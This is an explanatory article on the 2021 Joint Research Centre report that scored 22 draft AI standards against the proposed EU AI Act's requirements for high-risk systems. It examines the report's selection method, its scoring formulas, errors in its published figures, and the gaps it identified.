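# The 2021 Joint Research Centre report mapping AI standards to the draft EU AI Act

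## What the 2021 report is and why it was written

*AI Standardisation Landscape* (2021), by Stefano Nativi and Sarah De Nigris, is a technical report (JRC125952) from the Joint Research Centre (JRC), the European Commission's science and knowledge service. Its subtitle refers to the "state of play" in AI standards and to their connection with the Commission's proposed AI rules. Nativi and De Nigris compared technical standards for artificial intelligence (AI), many of them still in preparation, with the requirements of the AI Act, the European Union's general law on AI. A technical standard is a document in which experts agree on how to make, test or manage something, such as the standard for USB plugs or ISO 9001, which companies use to organise their quality checks. The report used the Commission's original proposal for the Act, published on 21 April 2021. The EU adopted an amended version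 in 2024 as Regulation (EU) 2024/1689.

The report is part of AI Watch, a service the Commission launched in December 2018 to monitor how AI develops and spreads in Europe. It is the third version of the study, revised to reflect comments from stakeholders and the wording of the official proposal. Two disclaimers at the front state that the findings do not represent Commission policy and that matching a standard to a legal requirement does not mean endorsing the standard.

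Officials from DG CNECT, the Commission department for digital policy, helped the authors with the legal requirements and with revising the report. Reviewers from several standards bodies, including ETSI and IEEE, sent comments, so some of the organisations whose documents the report covers could influence the text. This involvement probably made the report more accurate, but it is a reason not to read it as an outside audit.

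A later JRC report with almost the same name, *AI Watch: Artificial Intelligence Standardisation Landscape Update* (Soler Garrido, Tolan and colleagues, 2023), examined IEEE standards in January 2023. It is a separate study by different authors, and the scores for 22 standards documents come only from the 2021 report.

### How EU law uses standards

The AI Act proposal grew out of a White Paper of February 2020, in which the Commission argued that Europe needed better rules for the risks of AI to safety and fundamental rights. The Commission based the proposed law on the New Legislative Framework, the model for much EU product legislation. Under this approach, legislators set the objective and technical specialists work out the detail. The approach dates from 1985, when the EU began to restrict such laws to "essential requirements", according to the European Ombudsman.

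The AI Act proposal sets its most detailed rules for high-risk AI systems. These belong to categories, such as software that screens job applicants, that must meet set requirements before anyone sells them or puts them into use. One requirement is that people can effectively oversee the system while it runs. The proposal doesn't specify which controls the operator should have or how a manufacturer should test them.

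To fill in that detail, the Commission sends a standardisation request to one or more of the three standards bodies that EU law recognises. The request identifies the legal requirements the standards should cover, and the bodies' expert committees then write the standards. Commission staff do not draft the text, but according to the European Commission's *General FAQ* on AI standards, they attend the meetings as observers to catch problems early.

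A standard written in response to such a request is a harmonised standard, but it has no special legal effect until the Commission has assessed it. If the Commission finds that the standard reflects the law, it publishes a reference to it in the Official Journal, the EU's gazette. That citation creates a presumption of conformity, which means that authorities must assume a company following the standard meets the legal requirements it covers, unless they can prove otherwise. The Commission explains in its *Draft standardisation request for the AI Act* that the presumption extends no further than the standard's own content. For example, a company that followed a standard on logging would not be presumed to meet its duties on training data.

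Using harmonised standards is voluntary. A company can choose any other technical solution, but it then does not get the presumption of conformity and has to show for itself that the solution satisfies the law. This gives companies a strong incentive to follow a cited standard.

None of this had happened for AI when Nativi and De Nigris wrote their report. The European Commission intended to issue a first request during 2022, according to its rolling plan for ICT standardisation. The first citation of an AI Act standard came only in October 2026, as Ingenieros.es reported in *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada* (2026).

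In their *Business Plan for JTC 21* (2022), the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC estimated that a European standard takes roughly three to five years to develop, and that the Act's expected timetable required finished standards by the end of 2024. A committee starting from scratch in 2022 would have missed that date even if it took only three years. International committees had already been writing AI standards for some years, and Europe could save time by adopting any that fitted the law. Where a standard fitted only in part, the European committees needed to know what was missing.

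### The organisations that write the standards

Most international work on AI standards takes place in ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42 (SC 42), a joint committee of the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC). The Commission's rolling plan lists eight published SC 42 standards and 22 projects under way at about this time, on subjects from vocabulary and data quality to risk management. SC 42 is the most important body for the 2021 report because 16 of the 22 documents that Nativi and De Nigris scored came from its programme.

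The survey also covers two other international organisations, ITU-T and IEEE. ITU-T is the telecommunication standards sector of the International Telecommunication Union, and its AI documents deal largely with networks. One covers the use of machine learning to assure service quality on 5G. IEEE, a professional association of engineers, has put much of its effort into ethics. More than 700 volunteers spent three years on its guidance document *Ethically Aligned Design*, and its 7000 series of standards also addresses ethical concerns.

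In Europe, EU law reserves the term "European Standard" for the output of three bodies:

- CEN, the European Committee for Standardisation, which is the regional counterpart of ISO
- CENELEC, the European Committee for Electrotechnical Standardisation, the counterpart of IEC
- ETSI, the European Telecommunications Standards Institute, the counterpart of ITU-T

ETSI began working on AI security early, setting up a group on Securing Artificial Intelligence in October 2019. The group studies how to use AI for defence, how to resist attacks that use AI, and how to protect AI systems. It produced the other six scored documents.

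An international standard can become a European one through agreements between international and European standards bodies, the best known being the Vienna Agreement between ISO and CEN. The European committee can put an existing ISO document to a European enquiry and formal vote, hand a new project to ISO under the agreement, or write its own text in a working group. European standards can also cite international ones without adopting them in full.

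Adopting a standard does not by itself create a presumption of conformity, because the Commission must still assess the standard against the law and cite it. The Commission says it prefers international standards where they match the AI Act and new European ones where they do not. In 2021 the European side expected a good match. Patrick Bezombes (2021) predicted in a slide presentation, *AI and Cybersecurity*, that most SC 42 standards would form the basis of the EU's own.

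Bezombes co-chaired the Focus Group on AI, which CEN and CENELEC had created to work out what Europe needed. Sources differ on when the group started. The Commission's rolling plan gives December 2018, Bezombes gives 2019, and Nativi and De Nigris give 2020, the year it delivered its final report. More than 80 experts backed that report, a road map for AI standards. The group also wrote a response to the Commission's White Paper, then disbanded.

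Its successor is a permanent committee, CEN-CENELEC Joint Technical Committee 21 (JTC 21). The two bodies announced it on 3 March 2021 in *CEN and CENELEC launched a new Joint TC on Artificial Intelligence*, seven weeks before the Commission published its proposal. Danish Standards, Denmark's national standards body, runs the secretariat. JTC 21 began work on 1 June 2021. Its tasks were to identify and adopt suitable international standards, especially those from SC 42, and to write European ones where EU law or European values called for something different.

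Nativi and De Nigris drew on the Focus Group's work, and they describe both the group and the new committee, JTC 21, in an annex. They had no CEN-CENELEC standards to score because JTC 21 was only months old. Its business plan still listed the detailed work programme as under development in March 2022. None of the 22 documents they scored was a harmonised standard, and many were drafts, so the 2021 report assesses documents that harmonised standards might be based on.

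### The eight requirements

To compare standards with the proposal, Nativi and De Nigris condensed its rules for high-risk AI systems into eight requirements. In their order, and in plainer words than the law's, these are:

1. Data and data governance. Developers who train a model must use datasets that meet quality criteria. This applies to the data from which the model learns, the data for tuning it and the data for the final independent test. Systems that involve no training need sound data management too.
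2. Technical documentation. Before the system goes on sale, the provider must prepare a file that describes it and demonstrates that it complies with the law. The file covers how the provider built the system and how people can monitor and control it, and the provider has to keep it up to date.
3. Record-keeping. The system must automatically log events while it operates, so that someone can later trace what happened.
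4. Transparency and provision of information to users. Users must be able to interpret the system's output and use it appropriately, with instructions that state its purpose, its tested accuracy and its known risks. "User" here means a person or organisation operating the system in a professional capacity, such as a hospital, and not the patient.
5. Human oversight. The people in charge must be able to understand the system's limits, disregard or reverse its output, and stop it. They also need to be aware of automation bias, the habit of trusting a machine too readily.
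6. Accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. The system must perform well enough for its purpose throughout its life. It must also withstand errors and attacks, including data poisoning, in which an attacker tampers with the training data.
7. Risk management system. The provider must identify, evaluate and reduce risks continuously, from design to retirement. The process has to take in foreseeable misuse and consider whether children are likely to have access to the system.
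8. Quality management system. The provider must have written policies and procedures for running the whole operation. They cover design control, testing and data management, as well as monitoring after the sale and the reporting of serious incidents.

Quality management differs somewhat from the other requirements because it concerns how a company works more than how a particular system behaves. The requirements also overlap, so one standard can be relevant to several of them. For example, the instructions for users have to describe the oversight measures, and the quality management system has to include risk management.

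Much of the proposal's wording is too vague for an engineer to test a product against. For example, it calls for an "appropriate" level of accuracy and for operation that is "sufficiently transparent". Technical documentation is the main exception. An annex to the proposal sets out what the documentation must contain, so Nativi and De Nigris doubted that it needed a standard.

### Aims and exclusions

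The report aimed to survey the international standards relevant to high-risk AI, relate them to the proposal's requirements, and judge how well they could put those requirements into practice, including where gaps remained. It was meant to contribute to a European road map of the standards that the Act would need. The Commission later made this kind of work a regular part of its rolling plan, in which it asks the JRC to coordinate with standards bodies on gap analysis so that they can plan what to write next.

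Three exclusions narrow the results. The first is biometrics, the use of physical or behavioural traits such as faces to identify people. Nativi and De Nigris called it an important topic for the future regulation, but noted that many ISO standards on it already existed and that new projects were likely. The omission is still large, because the proposal contained specific rules on remote biometric identification.

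The report also did not consider the intellectual property terms attached to each standard, so a standard could score well even if its licensing conditions made it expensive or awkward for a small company to use.

Finally, the report leaves IEEE and ITU-T standards out of its detailed analysis. It includes them in a preliminary mapping, based mainly on abstracts and expert opinion, but defers analysis of their full texts to an updated version. A gap in the detailed scores therefore shows only that standards from SC 42 and ETSI's security group did not cover a subject, and another organisation may already have done so. This could matter a great deal for human oversight, for which the preliminary mapping had seven entries from IEEE and none from ISO or IEC.

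## How the report selected and scored standards

Nativi and De Nigris collected nearly 140 AI specifications, kept about 90 that seemed relevant to the proposed Act, and analysed the full text of the 22 they scored.

### From 140 documents to 22

The report's first list drew on earlier surveys, including one by the EU-funded project StandICT.eu and one from the University of Oxford. It also drew on the standards bodies' websites, published road maps and consultations with committee members. The list was broad enough to include documents only loosely connected to AI, such as standards on big data.

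They then sorted the documents along two dimensions. The first separates horizontal standards, which apply across sectors, from vertical ones, which serve a single sector or application, such as ETSI's work on recording events in digital health care. The second separates foundational standards, which settle basic matters such as vocabulary, from implementation standards, which give engineers technical detail. Nativi and De Nigris favoured horizontal implementation standards that dealt with the risks of AI. They also looked for "first-level" standards, which a company would set out to follow, rather than the supporting standards that these build on.

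About 90 documents passed this loose filter. The annexes that describe them include ETSI requirements for communication between authorities in an emergency, an ITU-T framework for flying civilian drones and an IEEE project on rating the trustworthiness of news sources.

The preliminary mapping linked these documents to the Act's eight requirements, based mainly on their abstracts. Where experts disagreed, it included all their opinions without reconciling them. An entry in the mapping therefore means only that at least one expert saw a connection. It doesn't show which part of the requirement the standard addresses, or how thoroughly.

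For the detailed analysis, Nativi and De Nigris chose 22 documents that looked promising in the mapping and whose full text they could obtain. Access to the text was probably the more important criterion. Under transparency, for example, the mapping has 16 entries from IEEE and seven from ISO/IEC, yet none of the 22 documents is from IEEE. Soler Garrido, Tolan and colleagues (2023) explain in *Artificial Intelligence Standardisation Landscape Update* that complete IEEE texts were not available at the time. Two of the 22 do not appear in the mapping's overview: ISO/IEC 20547-3, on the architecture of big data systems, and ETSI's SAI 006, on the role of hardware in AI security.

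Reading the full texts changed some results completely. The mapping had no ISO/IEC entries for human oversight, but the detailed analysis gives the maximum score there to three ISO/IEC drafts, on AI risk management (ISO/IEC 23894-2), governance (ISO/IEC 38507) and management systems (ISO/IEC 42001). The mapping links ISO/IEC 24372, an overview of computational approaches to AI, to documentation and transparency, but the detailed analysis gives it zero for everything. Abstracts were evidently a poor guide to what the standards contained, so there is reason for caution about the IEEE and ITU-T entries that nobody had checked against a full text.

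### Searching the standards for legal requirements

The detailed analysis began with the law. Nativi and De Nigris rewrote the eight requirements as 24 sub-requirements, each with a subject and a list of the points that the legal text makes about it. Human oversight, for example, has three:

| Sub-requirement | What it covers |
|---|---|
| SR.1 | Oversight that prevents or minimises risks to health and safety |
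| SR.1.1 | Oversight measures for the provider or the user to put in place |
| SR.1.2 | Understanding the system's limits, its output and automation bias, and knowing how to override or stop it |

They next drew up a list of search terms for each requirement, taking some from the legal text and adding technical vocabulary. The list for human oversight has twelve terms. Three name the subject itself ("human oversight", "human in the loop" and "human control"), and the other nine are more general: "risk", "safety", "health", "decision", "interpret", "prevent", "correct", "arrest" and "fundamental right".

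A computer program searched each standard for these terms and for places where several occurred together. It also took account of where in the document a term appeared and returned each match with the surrounding text. Experts then read the standards, using the matches as a guide, and judged whether the passages were relevant to the requirement.

The expert check was essential because the search terms are crude. Words such as "risk" and "decision" appear throughout documents on AI, mostly in passages unrelated to oversight. The list also omits "stop", "override" and "automation bias", although the sub-requirements include all three ideas, so a search alone could miss a relevant passage. In ISO/IEC 24372, the search found many relevant paragraphs, but the experts decided that they would not help anyone put the requirements into practice.

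Nativi and De Nigris describe this procedure as "less 'subjective'" than the first mapping. That is partly fair, because everyone worked from the same sub-requirements and search terms. But people still had to judge whether a passage counted, and Nativi and De Nigris do not state how many experts checked each standard or how disagreements were settled.

The later IEEE study used a different method. Soler Garrido and colleagues gave each document to two experts, who filled in a questionnaire independently and then met to agree on a result. Their score approximates the breadth of a standard's coverage multiplied by its depth. When they looked for gaps, they also applied stricter criteria, taken from discussions in a JTC 21 advisory group, that excluded early drafts and documents without formal provisions, such as technical reports. Five of the 16 ISO/IEC documents scored in 2021 were technical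 reports, and several others were at an early stage.

Nativi and De Nigris had recommended applying their procedure to later versions of the standards, but the JRC's next studies relied mainly on expert review instead. One of these, *Analysis of the preliminary AI standardisation work plan* (Soler Garrido, Fano Yela and colleagues, 2023), assessed JTC 21's plans using an approach it describes as "independent expert-based".

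### The operationalisation index

The operationalisation index measures how much of a requirement a standard addresses. For each sub-requirement, a standard gets 1 if the experts accepted at least one passage as relevant, and 0 if they accepted none. Its score for the whole requirement is the number of sub-requirements it matches divided by the number that the requirement has. For a standard *s* and a requirement *k*:

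O(s, k) = matched sub-requirements of k ÷ all sub-requirements of k

A standard that matches one of the three parts of human oversight therefore scores 0.33. The score does not measure depth, so one useful paragraph counts as much as a whole chapter. The formula also does not use the program's information on where a term appeared.

The standard's total is the average of its scores across the requirements, leaving out any that are zero:

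O(s) = [O(s, 1) + O(s, 2) + … + O(s, 8)] ÷ number of scores above zero

ISO/IEC TS 4213, a draft specification on assessing how well machine learning systems classify things, is a useful example because its published total is wrong. The report has a data sheet for each standard that lists the sub-requirements it matches. For TS 4213 these are:

| Requirement | Matched | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Data and data governance | 1 of 2 | 0.50 |
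| Transparency | 1 of 4 | 0.25 |
| Accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity | 2 of 2 | 1.00 |
| Risk management system | 1 of 6 | 0.17 |
| Quality management system | 1 of 2 | 0.50 |

The scores add up to 2.42, and dividing by five gives 0.48. But the report's main table of scores lists 0.58, and the data sheet lists 0.6. The table's other 21 totals match the scores in their rows, apart from small rounding differences, so 0.58 is probably a typo for 0.48.

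The report classes totals from 0.5 up to 0.7 as medium. Ten standards in the table fall in that range, but the report's discussion counts nine, five from ISO/IEC and four from ETSI. Nine is correct if TS 4213's total is 0.48, which is below the medium range.

The count does not settle the question, because another standard also has two totals. ISO/IEC TR 24029-1, on the robustness of neural networks, has 0.51 in the table and 0.46 on its data sheet. Using the lower total for this standard instead would also leave nine medium standards. Using the lower totals for both would leave eight, the number the report gives a few pages later. For TR 24029-1, the formula supports the table, since the standard's matches give 0.52 before rounding.

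#### What leaving out the zeros does

Nativi and De Nigris left out zeros so that a specialised standard would not score lower for omitting subjects outside its scope. That aim is reasonable, since a standard on accuracy is not expected to cover record-keeping. But leaving out zeros makes the totals hard to compare.

A standard's total is the average of its scores, leaving out zeros. ETSI's SAI 003, on security testing, matches one of the two parts of the accuracy requirement and no other requirement. Its only nonzero score is 0.5, so its total is also 0.5. ISO/IEC 24668, on managing big data analytics, has nonzero scores for seven of the eight requirements, but most are low and its total is 0.30. If the average included zeros, SAI 003 would have a total of 0.06 and ISO/IEC 24668 would have 0.26.

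The rule can lower a standard's total because it addresses more requirements. TS 4213 has a perfect score on accuracy and would have a total of 1 if it addressed nothing else, but its partial coverage of four other requirements lowers the total to 0.48. Nativi and De Nigris noticed the same effect in TR 24029-1, whose total they call low because it contributes so little outside accuracy and robustness. The total is best read as a standard's average strength on the requirements it addresses. Only the eight separate scores show how much of the Act it covers.

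#### Scores that do not follow the formula

ISO/IEC 24668 has another problem. Its data sheet lists far more matches than its scores reflect:

| Requirement | Matched | Score by the formula | Published score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data and data governance | 1 of 2 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Record-keeping | 2 of 2 | 1.00 | 0.25 |
| Transparency | 4 of 4 | 1.00 | 0.12 |
| Human oversight | 3 of 3 | 1.00 | 0.33 |
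| Accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity | 2 of 2 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| Risk management system | 2 of 6 | 0.33 | 0.16 |
| Quality management system | 1 of 2 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| **Total** | | **0.76** | **0.30** |

A total of 0.76 would move the standard from the low group to the high group, level with ISO/IEC 38507 and just behind ISO/IEC 42001, which has the highest total.

Two other documents have published scores lower than the formula gives. ISO/IEC 20547-3 matches one of the two parts of quality management, so it should score 0.5, but its published score is 0.25. ISO/IEC 5259-1, an introduction to data quality, has 0.25 instead of 0.5 for both data governance and quality management.

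The most likely explanation is that the experts gave partial credit where a standard touched on a subject only briefly. That may have been sensible, but the formula allows only 0 or 1 for each sub-requirement, and the report has no rule for scores in between. The experts seem to have given other standards full credit for every match, so the scores may not all be on the same scale.

The report also has smaller inconsistencies. It lists 24 sub-requirements, but its table of matches has columns for only 23. The missing one covers systems that keep learning after they are sold, and measures to stop their output from distorting what they learn. It belongs to the accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity requirement, which is therefore scored out of two instead of three. A perfect score on that requirement, such as the one for TS 4213, would fall to 0.67 if the standard had nothing on self-learning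 systems. The same table has an empty row for ISO/IEC TR 24028, an overview of trustworthiness in AI, although its data sheet lists three matches.

The data sheets show which sub-requirements each standard matched, so outsiders can find errors like these. Nativi and De Nigris also prepared a table for each standard linking its relevant content to the sub-requirements, but they left these tables out of the public version for intellectual property reasons, so outsiders cannot check the matches themselves. To repeat the scoring, they would have to obtain the same drafts and make the judgements again.

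### The suitability index

A standard may address the right subjects and still be of little use, perhaps because it is an early draft or has no procedure for checking compliance. The suitability index combines the operationalisation total with four other properties:

- Domain generality, which is higher for a standard that applies across sectors and technologies.
- Compliance management, which reflects whether there are ways to show that a product follows the standard. Nativi and De Nigris name three, testing, inspection and certification, and score this property in thirds. No standard got more than two thirds.
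- Typology, the type of document. Harmonised standards rank highest, followed by international standards and technical specifications, with technical reports at the bottom.
- Maturity, or how far the document has advanced from preliminary idea to publication.

With *O* for the operationalisation total and *G*, *C*, *T* and *M* for these four properties in order, the formula is:

S = (w₁O + w₂G + w₃C + w₄T + w₅M) ÷ m

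Each *w* is a weight between 0 and 1, and *m* is a factor that puts the result on a common scale. A standard with an operationalisation total of zero gets a suitability of zero.

Nativi and De Nigris calculated the index twice, because different readers need different things. People putting the Act into effect could afford to wait for a good draft to mature, since adoption was unlikely before 2023. Developers wanted something they could use straight away. The two sets of weights, worked out from the fractions in the report, are:

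| Component | Regulators | Developers |
|---|---|---|
| Operationalisation | 1 | 1 |
| Domain generality | 0.175 | 2.8 |
| Compliance management | 0.125 | 2 |
| Typology | 0.25 | 4 |
| Maturity | 0.075 | 1.2 |

All four of the developers' additional weights exceed the report's limit of 1. They are also 16 times the regulators' weights, although Nativi and De Nigris write that they increased them by a factor of four. They appear to have divided by 0.25 when they meant to divide by 1. Dividing by 1 would have produced weights of 0.7, 0.5, 1 and 0.3, which are four times the regulators' weights and within the limit.

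Operationalisation makes up 62% of the total weight for regulators. For developers, it would make up 29% with the weights that Nativi and De Nigris apparently intended, but it makes up only 9% with the published ones. The developers' index would then depend almost entirely on a standard's document type and how far it had advanced, and little on whether it addressed the Act. The calculation may have used the correct weights, with the mistake only in the printed ones.

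Even the intended weights do not fit the stated purpose very well. The developers' version was meant to give maturity more importance, but it does so only relative to operationalisation. All four additional weights rise by the same factor, so maturity accounts for 12% of their sum in both versions, the smallest share of the four, while typology accounts for 40%. A developer looking for a finished text could therefore find an early draft of an international standard ranked above a published technical report. Domain generality accounts for another 28%, but it cannot have separated the documents much, because the data sheets describe all 22 as horizontal.

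Readers can estimate how much the weighting error affected the results because each data sheet has a diagram showing the standard's values for the properties in the index. Recalculating the results exactly is harder because the report does not give the value of *m*.

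## What the scores showed and how far they can be trusted

Nativi and De Nigris concluded that Europe could build on existing work, because standards bodies had already published or started many relevant documents. Of the 22 they scored, 19 would help put at least one requirement into practice. The other three scored zero throughout. They were ISO/IEC 24372, the overview of computational approaches, and two documents from ETSI's security group: SAI 001, which defines threats to AI systems, and SAI 004, which describes the difficulties of securing them.

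The highest totals went to ISO/IEC 42001 (0.79), which sets requirements for how an organisation manages its AI, and ISO/IEC 38507 (0.76), which advises boards on governing its use. ISO/IEC 38507 ranks second because the totals are averages that leave out zeros. It scored zero on three of the eight requirements, and counting those zeros would lower its total to 0.48. ISO/IEC 23894, on risk management, is the only document that scored above zero on every requirement, so its total of 0.66 would not change. It matches 17 of the 23 sub-requirements in the table of matches, one fewer than ISO/IEC 42001.

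### Results for each requirement

The separate scores are more informative than the totals. Nativi and De Nigris call a score of 0.7 or more "very high" and one from 0.5 up to 0.7 "high".

| Requirement | Best score | Documents that reached it |
|---|---|---|
| Data and data governance | 0.50 | 14 documents: 12 from ISO/IEC, plus ETSI SAI 002 and SAI 005 |
| Technical documentation | 0.50 | ISO/IEC 23894, 24027 and 42001 |
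| Record-keeping | 0.50 | ISO/IEC 23894 |
| Transparency | 1.00 | ISO/IEC 23894, 24027 and 38507 |
| Human oversight | 1.00 | ISO/IEC 23894, 38507 and 42001 |
| Accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity | 1.00 | ISO/IEC 4213, 5469, 24029-1 and 42001 |
| Risk management system | 0.83 | ISO/IEC 5338, 5469, 23894, 38507 and 42001 |
| Quality management system | 1.00 | ISO/IEC 5259-3 and 42001 |

By these scores, 17 documents reached at least 0.5 on some requirement, although the report's discussion counts only 14.

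ETSI's documents counted toward only two requirements. Four scored 0.5 on accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and two of them also scored 0.5 on data governance. This fits the group's purpose of studying security.

Record-keeping looks like the weakest area, with one document at 0.5 and ISO/IEC 24668 at 0.25. The formula would give ISO/IEC 24668 a perfect score, but 0.25 is probably closer to the truth. One of the requirement's two parts concerns what the logs contain, including which database the system checked its input against and who verified the result. ISO/IEC 24668 is a general framework for managing big data analytics, so it is unlikely to cover how to log those things.

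### The essential and core standards

To identify the most useful documents, Nativi and De Nigris formed two groups of nine "essential" standards. The operationalisation group contains every document with a very high score on at least one requirement. The suitability group contains documents that did well on the suitability index with both the regulators' and the developers' weights. Six standards belong to both groups, and Nativi and De Nigris call these the core standards:

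| Core standard | Subject | Stage when scored |
|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 4213 | Measuring how well machine learning systems classify things | Committee |
| ISO/IEC 5338 | Processes for the life cycle of an AI system | Preparatory |
| ISO/IEC 23894 | Managing the risks of AI | Committee |
| ISO/IEC 24027 | Bias in AI systems and in decisions people make with them | Committee |
| ISO/IEC 38507 | How boards should govern the use of AI | Enquiry |
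| ISO/IEC 42001 | An organisation's management system for AI | Preparatory |

None of the six was a finished standard. ISO develops standards in seven stages, of which the third is preparatory, the fourth committee and the fifth enquiry. ISO/IEC 42001, which had the highest total of all, was still a working draft and was not published in final form until December 2023. The core standards were scored on texts that committees could still change substantially.

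The operationalisation group also includes three documents outside the core:

- ISO/IEC 5259-3, on managing data quality
- ISO/IEC 5469, on functional safety
- ISO/IEC 24029-1, on the robustness of neural networks

ISO/IEC 5469 and 24029-1 are technical reports, the lowest-ranked document type in the suitability index, which helps explain why they were not in the suitability group.

It is harder to explain why the suitability group leaves out ISO/IEC 5259-3 but includes ISO/IEC 5259-2 and 5259-4, from the same series on data quality. According to the data sheets, all three have the same document type, generality and stage, but ISO/IEC 5259-3 has a higher operationalisation total and a better result for compliance management, so the formula must rank it above the other two whatever the weights. Its omission looks like a mistake, and correcting it would give the core group a seventh member.

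The core standards do not form a coherent set that a company could simply adopt together. Nativi and De Nigris note that committees usually write specifications independently, so a core standard may overlap with others or cover a different aspect of the same subject. *Mapping the Regulatory Learning Space for the EU AI Act* (2025) adds that similar concepts or controls from different ISO/IEC committees may conflict.

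### The three gaps

Nativi and De Nigris named three sub-requirements that none of the scored documents addressed:

- data practices for high-risk systems that developers build without training a model, such as a system that follows hand-written rules
- the existence of a single technical documentation file for a system
- within risk management, attention to whether children can access the system

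The evidence for the gap on children is the strongest, because the search terms for risk management included "child", a distinctive word that a program can find easily. The search terms for data governance had no term to pick out systems built without training, and those for technical documentation had none for a single file. Those two findings depend on what the experts noticed as they read.

The gaps also differ in importance. A single documentation file is paperwork, and it is hard to see what a technical standard would add. Nativi and De Nigris doubted that technical documentation needed a standard at all, and noted that standards supporting EU product law have not traditionally covered it. Children's access matters more because it can change which risks a provider has to consider.

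Nativi and De Nigris did not name human oversight as a gap, and three documents have perfect scores for it. They still thought it might need vertical standards, written for particular sectors or uses. Few of the horizontal standards they examined covered oversight, and those that did gave mostly broad guidance. They also argued that the right form of oversight depends on what the system does. A doctor checking a diagnosis and an engineer watching an industrial robot need different information and have different amounts of time to intervene.

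A similar argument applies to other requirements. Hernandez, Golpayegani and Lewis (2024), in *An Open Knowledge Graph-Based Approach for Mapping Concepts and Requirements*, give the example of a voice recognition system that misunderstands some accents. The acceptable level of risk may differ between a system that helps dispatch ambulances and one that assesses primary school pupils. A horizontal standard can specify how to measure the error rate, but it cannot easily set one limit for both uses.

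### How dividing the requirements affected the scores

The highest possible score on a requirement depends partly on how Nativi and De Nigris divided it. They split data governance into two parts, one for systems that involve training and one for systems that do not. No document addressed systems without training, so none could score above 0.5. They acknowledged this limit, and their table shows that data governance was still the most widely covered requirement, with 14 documents reaching that maximum.

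Technical documentation has the same ceiling for a less convincing reason. One of its two parts covers eight items, from a general description of the system to the plan for evaluating it after sale. The other covers only the existence of a single file, yet it counts for half the score. If each item had counted equally, a standard that covered all eight items but not the single file would have scored 0.89.

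Risk management has six parts, so the leading documents lost only a sixth of the score for not covering children. They reached 0.83, which qualified as "very high". If the requirement had been divided into two parts, one of them about children, they could have scored at most 0.5. The difference between the "high" and "very high" requirements therefore depends partly on how finely Nativi and De Nigris divided the law.

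The score for accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity has a different problem. The table of matches omits the part on feedback loops in systems that keep learning after sale. If no document covered that part, the four perfect scores would fall to 0.67, just below the "very high" threshold, and the number of requirements with a very high score would drop from five to four.

This could also change the core group. If the threshold for the operationalisation group is 0.7, ISO/IEC 4213 would leave that group and lose its place in the core, because it has no very high score on any other requirement. Nativi and De Nigris print the threshold as 5.5, which is impossible on a scale from 0 to 1. If they meant 0.55, ISO/IEC 4213 would stay. Their original results are the same with either threshold, because no document scored between 0.5 and 0.75 on any requirement.

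ETSI's four scores on this requirement would fall from 0.5 to 0.33, and the totals for all four documents would move from the medium group to the low one. However, these are worst-case figures. The annexes describe ETSI's SAI 003 as dealing with systems that evolve as they learn, and ISO/IEC 24027 as covering continual learning. Either might have matched the missing part if the table had included it.

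### Why a match does not mean compliance

A match shows that a standard addresses a relevant subject, but a company could follow the standard and still fall short of the law. The matching passage may cover only part of the requirement, or recommend something that the law makes compulsory. It may also explain how to measure a property without setting an acceptable level. ISO/IEC 4213, for example, specifies ways to measure a classifier's performance, whereas the proposed Act requires a level of accuracy appropriate to the system's purpose.

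The scoring could be generous. ISO/IEC 24029-1, which provides background on existing methods for assessing the robustness of neural networks, has a perfect score for accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. The part on robustness has four points: backup and fail-safe measures, exploitation of the system's vulnerabilities, manipulation of training data, and appropriate cybersecurity. The data sheet lists only the second and third.

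The same document scored 0.5 on quality management for touching on three of the 13 items in one sub-requirement: compliance strategy, technical specifications and data management. The data sheet for ISO/IEC 20547-3, on big data architecture, lists the same three items, but that standard scored only 0.25.

ISO/IEC 5259-3 has a perfect score for quality management, although it is about data quality. Under the proposal, a provider's quality management system must also cover serious incidents, communication with authorities and monitoring after the sale. A data quality standard may be a useful part of such a system, but it could hardly provide all of it.

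The three perfect scores for human oversight need similar caution. One went to ISO/IEC 38507, which the report's own annex describes as a high-level advisory standard for boards. Such a standard could advise a board to make sure staff can stop an AI system without specifying what controls an engineer should build.

Experts checked the passages that Nativi and De Nigris's search found, so the scores were more than word counts and had some protection against false matches. The main weakness is that the formula gave full credit for a sub-requirement once the experts had accepted one passage. The abstract describes the gap findings as "initial reflections on the possible gaps".

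Hernandez and colleagues offer a more precise way to compare a law with a standard. They broke a draft of the Act into 118 requirements for providers, each stating who must do what. This number is not directly comparable with the 24 sub-requirements in the 2021 report, because it includes some additional duties and leaves out the article on human oversight. But their method can record partial matches instead of only yes or no.

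Hernandez and colleagues count a match as partial if the two texts define a concept differently, or if the law uses "shall" where the standard uses "should". The core standards ISO/IEC 23894 and 38507 both offer guidance, so many of the matches behind their high scores would probably count as partial under the second condition. Hernandez and colleagues also identified 23 terms, including "risk" and "children", that the Act's requirements use without an explicit definition. Until someone settles what such a term means, nobody can be sure whether a standard satisfies a requirement that uses it.

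### ISO/IEC 42001 compared with the Act

ISO/IEC 42001, the highest-scoring standard, has attracted the most outside scrutiny. An early paper, *Comparison and analysis of 3 Key AI documents* (Golpayegani, Pandit and Lewis, 2022), compares the standard's activities with those in the proposed Act and in the EU's assessment list for trustworthy AI, and presents the result as a data resource that others can extend.

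Later work identifies a basic difference in purpose between ISO/IEC 42001 and the Act. *Bridging AI Risk Frameworks* (2026) notes that the published standard, which has 38 controls, governs an organisation's processes and not the sale of a specific system. The standard also leaves the definition of high or unacceptable risk to the law, a contract or the context. *Self-Certification of High-Risk AI Systems* (2026) concludes that a company with an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate does not automatically comply with the Act. It contrasts the standard with an assessment catalogue from the German research organisation Fraunhofer, which takes assessors through the technical properties of an individual system.

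The criticism extends to quality management, where ISO/IEC 42001 received the maximum score of 1 in 2021. The European Commission now states that the standard's goals and definitions do not align with the quality management system that the Act requires. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) also reports that the standard does not cover all of the Act's quality management requirements. Nativi and De Nigris scored a draft of the standard that may have differed from the published text, and the draft Act differed from the final law. Even so, the maximum score was not a reliable sign that the standard would meet the Act's requirements.

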